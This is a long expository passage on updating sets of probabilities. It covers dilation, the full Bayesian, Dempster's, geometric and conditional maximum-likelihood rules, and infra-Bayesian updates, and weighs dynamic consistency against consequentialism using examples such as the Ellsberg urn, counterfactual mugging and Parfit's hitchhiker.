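Gong and Meng's most surprising theorem concerns convex capacities and questions with two answers. If such a question dilates an event under the geometric rule, it must contract the event under Dempster's rule, and vice versa. They illustrate this with an invented poll that asks which of two candidates people support and which of two parties they identify with. Some people skip one or both questions. The table shows one candidate's support in two versions of the poll, before and after learning a voter's party. Both versions are symmetric,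 so the result is the same for either party.

| | 40% answer both questions, 20% answer neither | 48% answer both questions, 4% answer neither |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the party | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Full Bayesian | 0.17 to 0.83, dilation | 0.23 to 0.77, dilation |
| Dempster's | 0.29 to 0.71, dilation | 0.375 to 0.625, contraction |
| Geometric | 0.33 to 0.67, contraction | 0.33 to 0.67, dilation |

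The geometric rule uses only people who stated their party. In both versions of the poll, a third of them back the candidate, a third back the rival and a third don't say. The rule's interval therefore stays the same, while the interval before learning someone's party narrows as more people answer. Dempster's rule also counts people who might belong to the party, including those who answered neither question, so its interval narrows sharply when that group shrinks. Whether learning someone's party appears to add or remove information can depend on how the rule treats missing answers.

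Gong and Meng add that each of the three rules fails at least one of two modest requirements, avoiding sure loss and being able to learn from complete ignorance. The full Bayesian rule fails the second, Dempster's rule fails the first, and the geometric rule fails both.

Their paper drew replies from defenders of other frameworks. Wheeler (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* that the theory of lower previsions, which starts from the prices at which an agent would accept gambles, avoids all of these anomalies except dilation. Liu and Martin (2021) claim in *Settle the Unsettling* that their inferential models, a different approach to statistical inference, are not susceptible to sure loss. Even if both claims are right, an agent that starts with a set of priors and must pick one of the three rules still faces the conflict.

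### When does dilation happen?

*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study of dilation under the full Bayesian rule. Its conditions concern whether an answer E is evidence for an event A under some priors in the set but not others. Under a prior p, E is evidence for A if p(A | E) is higher than p(A), and evidence against A if it is lower.

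Dilation must occur if, for every answer E, conditioning on E lowers the probability of A under some prior that gives A its lowest probability, and raises it under some prior that gives A its highest probability. The lower bound then falls and the upper bound rises.

If dilation occurs, then for every answer E, learning E must lower A's probability under each prior that gives A its lowest probability after E, and raise it under each prior that gives A its highest probability after E. If the set is closed and convex, it must also contain a prior under which A and E are independent. These conditions are necessary for dilation, but even together they don't guarantee it.

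When the agent starts with a precise probability for A, as in the coin and prisoner examples, every prior gives A the same probability. That probability is both the lowest and the highest, so the condition that guarantees dilation is also necessary for it. Dilation then occurs exactly when each answer is evidence for A under some priors and against A under others. In the coin example, a report that X = Y favours heads if the boxer is likely to win and tails if the wrestler is.

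Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, claimed to have found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for any closed, convex set. They strengthened the necessary conditions to cover priors that come close to the lowest or highest conditional probability as well as those that reach it. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that this is not enough. Their set consists of two priors and all mixtures of them:

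| | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Probability of A after the first answer | 3/11 | 5/6 |
| Probability of A after the second answer | 12/13 | 1/18 |

After the first answer, the lowest probability of A is 3/11, under the first prior. That prior initially gave A a probability of 5/8, so the answer is evidence against A under that prior and the mixtures close to it. The proposed conditions hold for both answers, but there is no dilation, because the lower probability of A has risen from 1/4 to 3/11. The conditions compare each prior's conditional probability of A with its own initial probability of A, whereas dilation depends on the lowest initial probability in the whole set. The counterexample refutes Pedersen and Wheeler's characterization but does not affect Seidenfeld and Wasserman's results.

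*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives an exact condition for dilation when a question has two answers. It works through the case of two priors under which A and the answer are equally strongly dependent but in opposite directions, so an answer that supports A under one prior counts against A under the other. Dilation then occurs if the uncertainty about the dependence is large enough compared with the uncertainty about A.

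They also show that dilation is hard to avoid. An agent with an imprecise probability for at least one event, and access to independent coins with known odds, can construct an event that dilates. In the three-colour urn example, the agent tosses two fair coins and counts a "hit" if the ball is red or both coins land heads. Red has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12, so a hit has a probability between 7/16 and 9/16. The agent then tosses a third fair coin. Let F be the event that this coin lands heads and there is a hit, or that it lands tails and there is no hit.

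Before the agent sees the third coin, F has a probability of exactly 1/2, because the coin is fair whatever the chance of a hit. If the coin lands heads, F is true exactly when there is a hit, so its probability is between 7/16 and 9/16. If the coin lands tails, F is true exactly when there is no hit, which has the same range of probabilities, so the agent's belief in F becomes less precise whichever way the coin lands.

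Changing the update rule doesn't help here. Every prior gives the third coin the same chance of heads, so maximum likelihood discards none of them. Dempster's formula and the geometric formula each divide by 1/2, as the full Bayesian rule does, so all four rules give 7/16 to 9/16. Gong and Meng's theorem about opposite behaviour doesn't apply, because the lower probabilities in this example do not form a convex capacity.

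Some sets are immune to this loss of precision if the agent doesn't add such coins. Suppose the four states are the possible results of two coin tosses. One agent allows any prior in which no state is more than 1.5 times as probable as another. Its probability for heads on the first toss ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, both before and after it learns the result of the second toss. Another agent allows any prior that mixes the uniform distribution, with weight 0.9, and an arbitrary distribution, with weight 0.1. Its interval starts narrower, at 0.45 to 0.55, but widens to about 0.41 to 0.59 whatever the second toss shows.

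Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove a general version for sets built around a uniform distribution that treat all regions of the same size alike. Of these sets, only those defined by a limit on the ratio between densities never dilate. Dilation depends on the set's shape rather than its size, so adding a coin with exactly known odds, which changes the shape, can make dilation possible again.

### A defect, or an honest report of ignorance?

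Pedersen and Wheeler describe two groups of critics. The first regards dilation as a refutation of imprecise probabilities. These critics argue that evidence should never increase ignorance, so a theory in which ignorance grows whichever answer is learned must be wrong. Roger White, for example, would avoid the problem by returning to single priors and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The second group accepts imprecise probabilities but rejects the full Bayesian rule. In Henry Kyburg's theory, an agent should use the most precise estimate available, so an agent that already has a precise probability for heads doesn't replace it with a vague one.

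Pedersen and Wheeler respond that dilation occurs only if the agent's evidence leaves open some dependence between the event and the answer. They argue that the most startling examples in the literature describe events as independent and then allow a dependence between them. On this view, the interval widens because the answer has made the coin's probability depend on something the agent never knew, not because the agent has lost knowledge of the coin.

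The independence must hold between the right pair of events, though. In the urn example above, the third coin is independent of the hit. But F depends on both, and it is independent of the coin only if the chance of a hit is exactly 1/2. Checking that the underlying events are independent of each other therefore doesn't rule out dilation.

In Gong and Meng's example of a clinical trial, losing precision seems to be the honest response. A random draw decides which of two treatments each of two patients, Oreta and Tang, will receive. Before the draw, symmetry gives Oreta a 1/2 chance of improving more than Tang. Once the assignment is known, her chance depends on which treatment is better, and nobody knows that. It would be odd to insist on 1/2 after the symmetry that justified it has disappeared. In a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, Constantinos Goutis made the general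 point that the imprecision was already present in the joint probabilities of the event and what the agent learns, and that the agent overlooks it by considering the event alone.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld disagree about how serious the problem is. They consider a gamble that pays 1 if A happens and is priced at A's lower probability. The agent finds the gamble acceptable before it learns anything new, but if dilation occurs, it finds the gamble unacceptable whatever it learns. According to their paper, Wasserman considers this kind of failure unacceptable.

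Part of the disagreement depends on why the agent has a set of priors. Wasserman and Seidenfeld take up Isaac Levi's distinction between an agent that has not yet worked out its exact probabilities and one whose beliefs are themselves indeterminate. The first can reduce or remove dilation by thinking harder about its priors, but the second has nothing left to work out. Gong and Meng add that how the interval is used also matters. Someone who treats it as an estimate of an unknown true probability has reason to object if it always widens, while someone who treats its ends as prices for bets will merely bet less often.

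The honest reading is a convincing account of belief, but it doesn't justify giving up the coin bet for 0.1. An agent can admit that it is ignorant about the coin after the report and still notice that accepting the swap whichever report it receives is a bad policy under every prior. The loss comes from combining the wider interval with a worst-case decision that ignores the other report.

### Paying to avoid free information

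The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single prior never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. Levi and Seidenfeld pointed out to Good that dilation conflicts with this result, and Good published a reply in 1974.

In the coin example, a full Bayesian agent that expects the offer of 0.1 can foresee that it will accept after either report. If it hears nothing, it keeps a bet worth 0.5. It should therefore pay any fee below 0.4 to stop the witness from speaking, because, given how it will behave, paying raises its expected payoff under every prior in its set.

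The argument extends to any dilation with finitely many answers. The lower probability of A falls after every answer, so some price lies below the old lower probability and above all the new ones. After any answer, the agent would sell a bet on A at that price, although the bet was worth more than that under every prior beforehand. An agent that anticipates such an offer has a reason to avoid learning the answer. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann noticed dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

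An agent may want to avoid information even without dilation, as the full Bayesian agent does in the three-colour urn when yellow pays 1. A preference for ignorance shows that the agent will abandon a plan, and dilation is only one possible cause of that.

Free information cannot have negative value for an infra-Bayesian agent that has chosen the best plan for all the answers together. Ignoring the answer is one of the available plans, so the best plan is worth at least as much as ignoring it, and the offsets ensure that the agent carries out the best plan.

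### Does the offset rule dilate?

Dilation is defined using a probability interval for the event after the news, but the infra-Bayesian update produces values for acts, and these values depend on the payoffs in the other branch. The figures below were calculated from the definition of the update and are not a published result.

Take the three prisoners again, and suppose the agent receives a constant payoff of c, between 0 and 1, if the guard says "C". The guard says "B". Applying the update to the set of priors described above gives

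value of a bet that pays 1 if A lives = c/(1 + c),

value of a bet that pays 1 if A dies = 1/(1 + c).

The two values always add up to 1, as they would for an agent with a precise probability. That apparent probability is 0 when c = 0, matching the geometric rule, and 1/2 when c = 1, matching Dempster's rule. At c = 1/2 it is 1/3, the same as before the guard spoke. By this test, the offset rule never dilates the prisoner's chance.

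But these values are not probabilities in the usual sense, because they aren't always proportional to the prize. A bet that pays x if A lives is worth x/(1 + c) when x is at most c, and c/(1 + c) when x is larger. With c = 1/2, the agent values a prize of 1/2 as much as a prize of 1. The value of a bet on A's death, however, is always proportional to the prize.

The verdict changes if one replaces the rescaled values with the sure payoff after "B" that the agent considers as good as each bet. With c = 1/2, this payoff is 1/4 for the bet that A lives and 1/2 for the bet that A dies. If one reads these as lower probabilities, A's chance of living is between 1/4 and 1/2, an interval that contains the original 1/3. The interval would be the same if the guard had said "C" and the agent would have received 1/2 after "B", so this looks like dilation.

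At some other payoffs, the result has the form of a sure loss instead. With c = 1, the second test gives A a chance of exactly 1/2 after either name, and with c = 0 it gives exactly 0. Whether the offset rule produces dilation therefore depends on the other branch's payoff and on how one extracts a probability from the agent's choices.

The agent avoids the apparent sure loss if it records its real payoffs. Suppose it has paid 0.60 for the bet that A dies, and someone then offers to sell it, for 0.45, the bet that A lives. If the agent declines after either name, its first bet has an expected profit of about 0.07 under every prior. If it buys the second bet after "B" but not after "C", its worst expected result is about −0.08, so it declines. The agent adds the second bet to the one it already holds and compares whole plans. A fixed probability of 1/2 would not lead it to do this.

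### A rule designed to avoid dilation

Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, proposes a rule for agents that have precise probabilities for the states they care about but don't know how to interpret a signal. The conditional maximum-likelihood rule, or CML, considers each state separately and uses the prior that makes the signal most likely in that state. For a signal E and a state s,

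new probability of s = max p(s and E) / sum over all states t of max p(t and E),

where each maximum runs over the set of priors. The result is always a single probability measure, so CML cannot dilate.

For the coin, "heads and X = Y" and "tails and X = Y" each have a largest probability of 1/2, so CML leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Ordinary maximum likelihood selects one set of priors for the whole signal, while CML can use a different prior for each state. Tang shows that the order in which independent signals arrive doesn't matter under CML.

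The rule also leads to cautious reactions when a signal's accuracy is uncertain. Suppose a state has a probability of 1/2, and a signal is right between 50% and 90% of the time. If the signal points to that state, CML uses 0.9 for the case in which the signal is right and 0.5 for the case in which it is wrong. The updated probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, compared with 0.7 for an agent that assumes the middle accuracy. Tang connects this with Yucheng Liang's finding that people under-react to such signals.

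Using a different prior for each state has drawbacks. In the prisoners example, Tang's formula gives A a probability of 1/2 after either name, so CML avoids dilation but exposes the agent to a sure loss. CML can also ignore evidence whose meaning all the agent's priors agree on. In one of Tang's own examples, three states start with equal probabilities, and the set consists of mixtures of two priors. After a signal, the first prior gives the states probabilities of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the second gives them 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. Updating any prior in the set raises the first state's probability from 1/3 to 4/9, yet CML leaves it at 1/3.

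CML agents are also easy to manipulate. Tang shows that someone who designs ambiguous signals for such an agent can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff the designer could get from any behaviour by the agent. The method also depends on starting with precise probabilities for the states. Its central axiom requires that a higher payoff in a state consistent with the signal matter at least as much after the signal as before. No maxmin updating rule can satisfy that axiom if the agent's set also contains different probabilities for the states.

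### Do people's beliefs dilate?

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested the prediction directly. Their subjects bet on an urn with known odds and then received a message about the outcome. A draw from a second urn, whose composition the subjects didn't know, determined whether the message was true.

Tang explains the logic with a fair coin and an urn of 100 balls, each red or blue in unknown proportion. A person holds a bet that pays $20 if the coin lands tails. They then hear a message about the toss, which is true if a ball drawn from the urn is red and false if it is blue. After hearing the message, they may exchange the bet for a lottery with a known 1/2 chance of winning $20.

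Suppose the person thinks the probability of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. After the message "tails", the bet wins exactly when the ball is red, so a full Bayesian maxmin agent values it at 0.3 × $20 = $6 instead of $10, assuming that utility is proportional to money. After "heads", the bet wins exactly when the ball is blue, and its value again falls to $6. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same values, because each message has a probability of 1/2 under every prior. Someone who likes ambiguity and values the bet by its best case would raise the value to $14. Under CML, the value would not change for either person.

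Shishkin and Ortoleva found that ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuation of the bet, while ambiguity-seeking subjects raised theirs substantially. The first result contradicts the full Bayesian prediction and fits CML. The second fits dilation and contradicts CML, so neither rule explains both groups. Subjects did react to such messages when the bet itself was on an ambiguous urn, which makes it less likely that they ignored anything hard to interpret.

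The stable valuations of ambiguity-averse subjects don't show which rule the subjects followed. They could have applied something like CML, or dismissed this particular message as useless. They could also have decided before the message that the bet was worth an even chance of winning and kept to that judgement whatever they heard, as an agent that carries out its plans would.

*Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) reports that ambiguous language had a significant effect on the choices of one group of subjects. Models in which a sender gains by being deliberately vague depend on receivers reacting this way, but Shishkin and Ortoleva's results suggest that many ambiguity-averse people would not do so if they started with a bet whose odds they knew.

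## Should payoffs in branches that did not happen still count?

After learning that the ball is not yellow, an agent with Ellsberg's preferences can either keep its two plans for the urn or ignore the yellow payoff, which it can no longer receive. It can't do both, although each looks reasonable.

### Why one of three principles has to go

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defines consequentialism to mean that an agent's preferences at any point in a decision depend only on the remaining uncertainty and the payoffs it can still reach. Forgone payoffs, events that didn't happen and the agent's past actions have no influence.

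In the urn example, dynamic consistency requires the agent to bet on black if yellow would have paid 0 and on red if yellow would have paid 1, but consequentialism requires the agent to rank the two bets the same way in both cases. Hanany and Klibanoff describe consequentialism as snipping the decision tree just after the news, which leaves the same remaining tree in both cases.

The argument also assumes that the agent judges a plan only by its payoff in each state, not by the number of steps leading to that payoff. Under that assumption, as Siniscalchi notes, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle and his method of updating. The conflict therefore affects every theory that allows Ellsberg's choices, not only maxmin expected utility.

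| Approach | What the agent gives up | Bet if yellow would have paid 0 | Bet if yellow would have paid 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian or geometric rule | dynamic consistency | black | black |
| Maximum likelihood or Dempster's rule | dynamic consistency | red | red |
| Full Bayesian rule on the urn's rectangular hull | one of Ellsberg's choices | black | black |
| Single prior with an even split | both of Ellsberg's choices | indifferent | indifferent |
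| Hanany and Klibanoff's rules | consequentialism | black | red |
| Infra-Bayesian update | consequentialism | black | red |

Rectangular sets are a compromise, since they rule out Ellsberg's choices only for some questions. This compromise may not be available in games. In *On dynamic consistency in ambiguous games*, Ellis (2018) considers players who each know their own type but not the others' types, and who initially differ only in their taste for outcomes. If all the players satisfy consequentialism and are dynamically consistent about what they themselves learn, they treat uncertainty about types as expected-utility maximizers would.

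### The case for counting them

In a 1989 article, Mark Machina objected to snipping the tree, which means ignoring the branches that did not happen. Snipping makes sense if the value of a payoff in one branch never depends on the other branches, but for an agent with Ellsberg's preferences it sometimes does.

Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. Benjamin loses the toss and asks for another, arguing that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She can refuse because Benjamin has already had his chance. If only the remaining outcomes mattered, she would have to agree, and she would face the same request after every toss.

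In the urn example, the yellow payoff plays the same role as Benjamin's chance. When yellow pays 1, an agent that plans to bet on red has a hedge against the possibility that the urn contains few red balls. The hedge pays nothing if the ball isn't yellow, but it was part of what made the plan good. The mother's case is easier to accept, though, because having treated Benjamin fairly still has value after the toss, while a hedge that didn't pay leaves nothing similar.

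The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and later follows it because it is the plan, even if it would choose differently after reconsidering the remaining options. By the standard it held at the start, it does better than an agent that reconsiders at every step. Hanany and Klibanoff place their rules in the tradition of Machina and McClennen because their rules also let earlier choices influence later ones.

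The losses from ignoring the other branch support this view. The strongest evidence comes from the coin and the unknown fight, where selling the bet on heads was a loss under every prior. The agent could have foreseen this loss, and even someone who rejects worst-case reasoning would count it as one. The urn is weaker evidence because the agent loses there only by its own worst-case standard.

### The case against

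The simplest objection is that the agent will not receive the yellow payoff whichever bet it makes now, so that payoff seems like the wrong basis for its choice.

Suppose two people have the same set of priors about the urn. Both have heard that the ball is not yellow, and both can now win 1 by betting on the right colour. One of them also holds a ticket that would have paid 1 if the ball were yellow. Under the infra-Bayesian update, she bets on red and the other person bets on black. Their choices differ only because of a ticket that can no longer pay out.

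The ticket holder also has to remember whether the ticket would have paid 1 or 0. If she forgets, she can't tell which bet to make, and nothing she could learn about the urn would help her.

Siniscalchi has a related worry that, under plan-dependent rules like Hanany and Klibanoff's, an agent that receives the same information in two different decision trees may perceive different amounts of ambiguity. The infra-Bayesian update partly avoids this problem. Before rescaling, the two people at the urn have the same measures over black and red and differ only in their offsets, which shows that they disagree because of the ticket and not because of the urn. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the ticket changes which priors each person keeps.

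### Are Ellsberg's choices the mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, conclude that the principle to give up is the one that permits Ellsberg's choices. They set out the argument at length in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). Their test of rationality, taken from Gilboa and Schmeidler, is whether people regret a choice once it has been explained to them, without any new information. People who judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone usually recognize the error when someone points it out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people should be similarly embarrassed by Ellsberg's choices once they see what those choices lead to over time.

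Their main example concerns sunk costs and also works with the running urn. Before the draw, the agent can pay a fee to raise the yellow payoff from 0 to 1. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red for a prize of 1. Paying the fee and betting on red is worth 2/3 minus the fee, while the best plan without the fee, betting on black, is worth 1/3. The agent therefore pays a fee of 0.30 and plans to bet on red, but refuses a fee of 0.35 and plans to bet on black.

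If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the fee has bought nothing. A dynamically consistent agent nevertheless bets on red if it paid the fee and on black if it didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare such an agent to students who resist their economics teachers' advice to ignore money already spent.

The comparison is not quite fair. The fee lowers every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change how a maxmin agent ranks its options. An agent that received the yellow payoff as a gift would also bet on red. Its choice depends on the hedge, not on the money spent, and the dispute is about whether a failed hedge may still count.

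An agent can avoid this behaviour by giving up dynamic consistency, but the agent may then pay to avoid free information, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein find just as absurd. They also object that plan-dependent rules let beliefs change with the agent's earlier choices, when only facts should change them. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit: people have learned to distrust bets whose odds someone else can manipulate, which serves them well in ordinary life, but they extend that distrust to an urn that nobody is manipulating.

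Siniscalchi accepts that these patterns occur but denies that they are irrational. A theorist modelling ambiguity can keep any two of three things: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Each combination gives a coherent theory, and disliking a combination is a preference about models. Siniscalchi would let agents reconsider their preferences for as long as they like before studying the preferences that remain. He still calls some behaviour irrational, such as that of a naive agent who doesn't foresee their own reversals and can end up with an option that is worse in every state.

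Siniscalchi's main correction is that an agent can choose to bet before hearing any news without disliking information. Betting early gives up information, but it also ensures that the agent chooses its bet according to its present preferences, and it may value that commitment. If it could commit itself to a complete plan, information could never hurt the agent.

A modified bet separates the two effects. In the running urn, suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 on black or yellow, worth 7/12, and a bet that pays 1 only on red, worth 1/4. If it waits to hear whether the ball is yellow before choosing, its best plan is to bet on red after "not yellow" and on black or yellow after "yellow". This plan pays 1 on red or yellow and is worth 2/3, so the information is worth 1/12 to an agent that can commit to the plan. A full Bayesian agent that can't commit will bet on black or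 yellow even after "not yellow", and so gets 7/12 whether it waits or not. Its inability to commit exactly cancels the value of the information, as in Siniscalchi's original example.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting an urge he didn't choose, while a model of uncertainty is a tool that the agent made and can replace. Siniscalchi agrees that an agent should drop a model if it dislikes the resulting choices, but replies that a preference that remains after reflection is as real as the smoker's urge.

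This reply shows that an agent can be inconsistent without being confused. But it does not explain why an agent that would pay almost 1/12 to bind itself should not get the same protection by taking into account what yellow would have paid.

### What news does the agent expect?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict depends on an unstated assumption about what the agent expects to learn. In Hill's example, an investor is considering a company that is testing its only drug. She knows the drug has a 1/3 chance of performing normally, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. Her options have the same structure as Ellsberg's bets. After the trials, the company tells her only whether the performance was bad.

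The standard argument treats her original choice as a plan for hearing that the performance was not bad. But she may not have expected the company to report whether the performance was bad. It could have reported whether the performance was good, published the full results or said nothing. Hill argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the possibilities the agent had in mind when planning, rather than to a decision tree the theorist drew.

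Suppose yellow pays 1 in the urn example, and the agent thinks it will either learn whether the ball is yellow or hear nothing. It still prefers red if it hears nothing, but prefers black if it hears "not yellow" and follows the full Bayesian rule. On Hill's account there is no contradiction, because its original preference for red agrees with its preference when it hears nothing, which is one of the cases it planned for.

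Hill also considers an agent that does expect to learn exactly whether the ball is yellow. Dynamic consistency then requires beliefs that are essentially rectangular for that question, which rules out Ellsberg's preferences. An agent with those preferences must therefore have expected some other range of news. This gives economists a reason to use rectangular sets in their models, because assuming that an agent faces a particular tree already limits the beliefs it can hold.

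On this account, an agent turns down information only if it would interfere with other information the agent expected to receive. Such information is not really free, so refusing it is not unreasonable.

Hill's argument works best when the agent doesn't know in advance which question it will learn the answer to, but in Hanany and Klibanoff's version of the urn it does know. Hill's result then leaves the agent with a rectangular set, and with the urn's rectangular hull the agent preferred a sure 0.3 to a bet with a known 1/3 chance of paying 1.

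The agent can also still do worse by its original standard when it is unsure what it will hear. Suppose yellow pays 1 and a fair coin, independent of the draw, decides whether the agent learns the answer or hears nothing. Under the original priors, a plan to bet on red in either case is worth 2/3, while a plan to bet on red after silence but on black after "not yellow" is worth 5/8. An agent that follows the full Bayesian rule carries out the second plan, which is worth 1/24 less.

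### When the other payoff depends on the agent's choice

In the urn problem, the agent's bet has no effect on what it would have received if the ball had been yellow. But in some problems, another party predicts the agent's choice and sets the payoff in the other branch based on that prediction. The unobserved branch can then matter even to an agent with a single prior.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a small payment. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a large prize only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

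| Policy | Payoff after tails | Payoff after heads | Expected payoff before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refuse after tails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Before the toss, the agent would choose a policy of paying. If the coin then lands tails, an agent that conditions on tails and compares the remaining payoffs, 0 for paying and 0.1 for refusing, refuses to pay.

An infra-Bayesian agent pays if it keeps a separate record for each policy. After seeing tails, it deletes the weight of 1/2 on heads but records how much heads contributed to each policy's expected payoff, which is 0.5 for paying and 0.05 for refusing. It then adds the contribution from tails, which is 0 for paying and 0.05 for refusing. Paying is therefore still worth 0.5 and refusing 0.1.

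With a single prior and a fixed payoff in the other branch, the offset adds the same amount to every option and cancels out. Here the offset differs between options, so it doesn't cancel, even though there is only one prior. The earlier result that a single-prior agent keeps its plans by using Bayes' rule assumed that the agent's choice in one branch could not change its payoffs in another. Without that assumption, the agent can't fill in the missing payoffs with one fixed act h and needs a separate measure and offset for each policy.

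Parfit's hitchhiker has a similar structure. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will give them a ride to the city only if he expects them to pay on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller would be better off not paying.

Appel assigns a traveller who would pay a 99% chance of reaching the city, and one who would refuse a 1% chance. The utilities are 0.4 for surviving and paying, 0.5 for surviving and keeping the money, and 0 for dying. The policy of paying therefore has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and the policy of refusing has an expected utility of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

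After arriving in the city, the infra-Bayesian agent still compares 0.396 for paying with 0.005 for refusing, so it pays. Both offsets are 0 because dying is worth 0, but the measures keep their total weights of 0.99 and 0.01. If the agent rescaled each policy's weight to 1 separately, it would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and refuse. So any rescaling has to use the same factor for every policy.

### Where the causal translation fails

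Keeping a separate hypothesis for every policy makes it hard to design practical learning algorithms. An ordinary causal model, in which the environment responds only to what the agent actually does, is easier to work with. Appel and Kosoy translate prediction problems into this form by creating one environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. If the agent deviates from the policy predicted in its environment, it receives a fictional reward called Nirvana. A high enough reward keeps that environment from being the worst case, so the agent plans for environments in which the prediction was correct.

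This works only if a misjudged agent has a good chance of reaching a situation where it can prove the prediction wrong. In counterfactual mugging, that chance is 1/2, the probability of tails. In Newcomb's problem, the agent always makes the choice that the predictor tried to anticipate. But if the driver mistakes a paying traveller for one who would refuse, he almost always leaves the traveller in the desert, where the traveller has no opportunity to pay.

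Let N be the utility of Nirvana. The translated hitchhiker problem then has these values.

| Policy | Driver expects payment | Driver expects refusal | Worst case if N = 100 | Worst case if N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | 0.01 × N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With N = 100, the model gives the right values. With N = 1, the highest payoff that the theory otherwise allows, the agent still pays but values that policy at only 0.01. Appel points out that small changes to such a problem can then lead to the wrong choice. For instance, the traveller might also have the option of trying to walk out of the desert, with an expected utility of 0.02. Under the translated model, the agent would choose to walk, although accepting the ride and paying is worth 0.396.

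Raising N doesn't help if the driver never makes a mistake, because a traveller he expects to refuse then has no chance of reaching the city. Paying and refusing therefore both have a worst case of 0. The original model, which assigns outcomes directly to policies, still values paying at 0.4 and refusing at 0, so the failure is in the translation, not in the update with offsets.

### When should the later self decide?

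The arguments for keeping a plan are made from the earlier self's point of view. In a discussion of the coin example, where an infra-Bayesian agent says "tails" after seeing heads, a commenter asked why the earlier self should be right and the later, indifferent self wrong. Kosoy answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, so nothing forces an agent to respect its earlier ones. The update rules describe how later selves would have to update if the earlier self could make them act as it wished. For a single prior, the required rule is Bayes' rule, and for infradistributions it is the update with offsets.

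Kosoy sees a practical reason to ask this question about learning algorithms. Researchers judge these algorithms by regret bounds defined from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet those bounds should stay consistent with that point of view.

But Kosoy also describes situations where the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own. An agent might learn from computations whose results it couldn't foresee. Its beliefs about the outside world, considered alone, then change in ways that the usual rule doesn't allow. The agent still can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it could, it would already have moved them. If the results of the computations are treated as evidence, the usual rule applies again.

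This qualification doesn't excuse the reversals in the urn, where the plan had already taken the news into account.

### Which principle do people follow?

People who make Ellsberg's choices can't satisfy both principles, so experimenters can test which one they violate. In *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) extended Ellsberg's three-colour problem so that subjects also made choices after receiving information. More subjects acted in line with consequentialism than with dynamic consistency, and the difference was larger among ambiguity-averse subjects. Dominiak and colleagues note in their data description that subjects who violated either principle were less confident in their answers, so some violations may reflect hesitation instead of a considered rejection of the principle.

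Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, used a variation of the same urn and asked subjects to choose both before and after a signal. Of their subjects, 42% were ambiguity neutral, and about two thirds of these (roughly 28% of the sample) satisfied both principles, as Bayesian expected-utility maximizers would.

About another third of the subjects were ambiguity averse. Most of them followed consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency. Violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as those of consequentialism. Bleichrodt and colleagues take this as support for dropping dynamic consistency when modelling ambiguity-averse behaviour.

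The classical rules therefore describe most ambiguity-averse people better than rules that count unobserved branches do. This doesn't settle which principle people should follow, since they may not have noticed what they lose through their reversals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test of rationality suggests a further experiment in which researchers explain the conflict to the subjects, let them revise their answers, and see whether they change their original bets, their later bets or neither.
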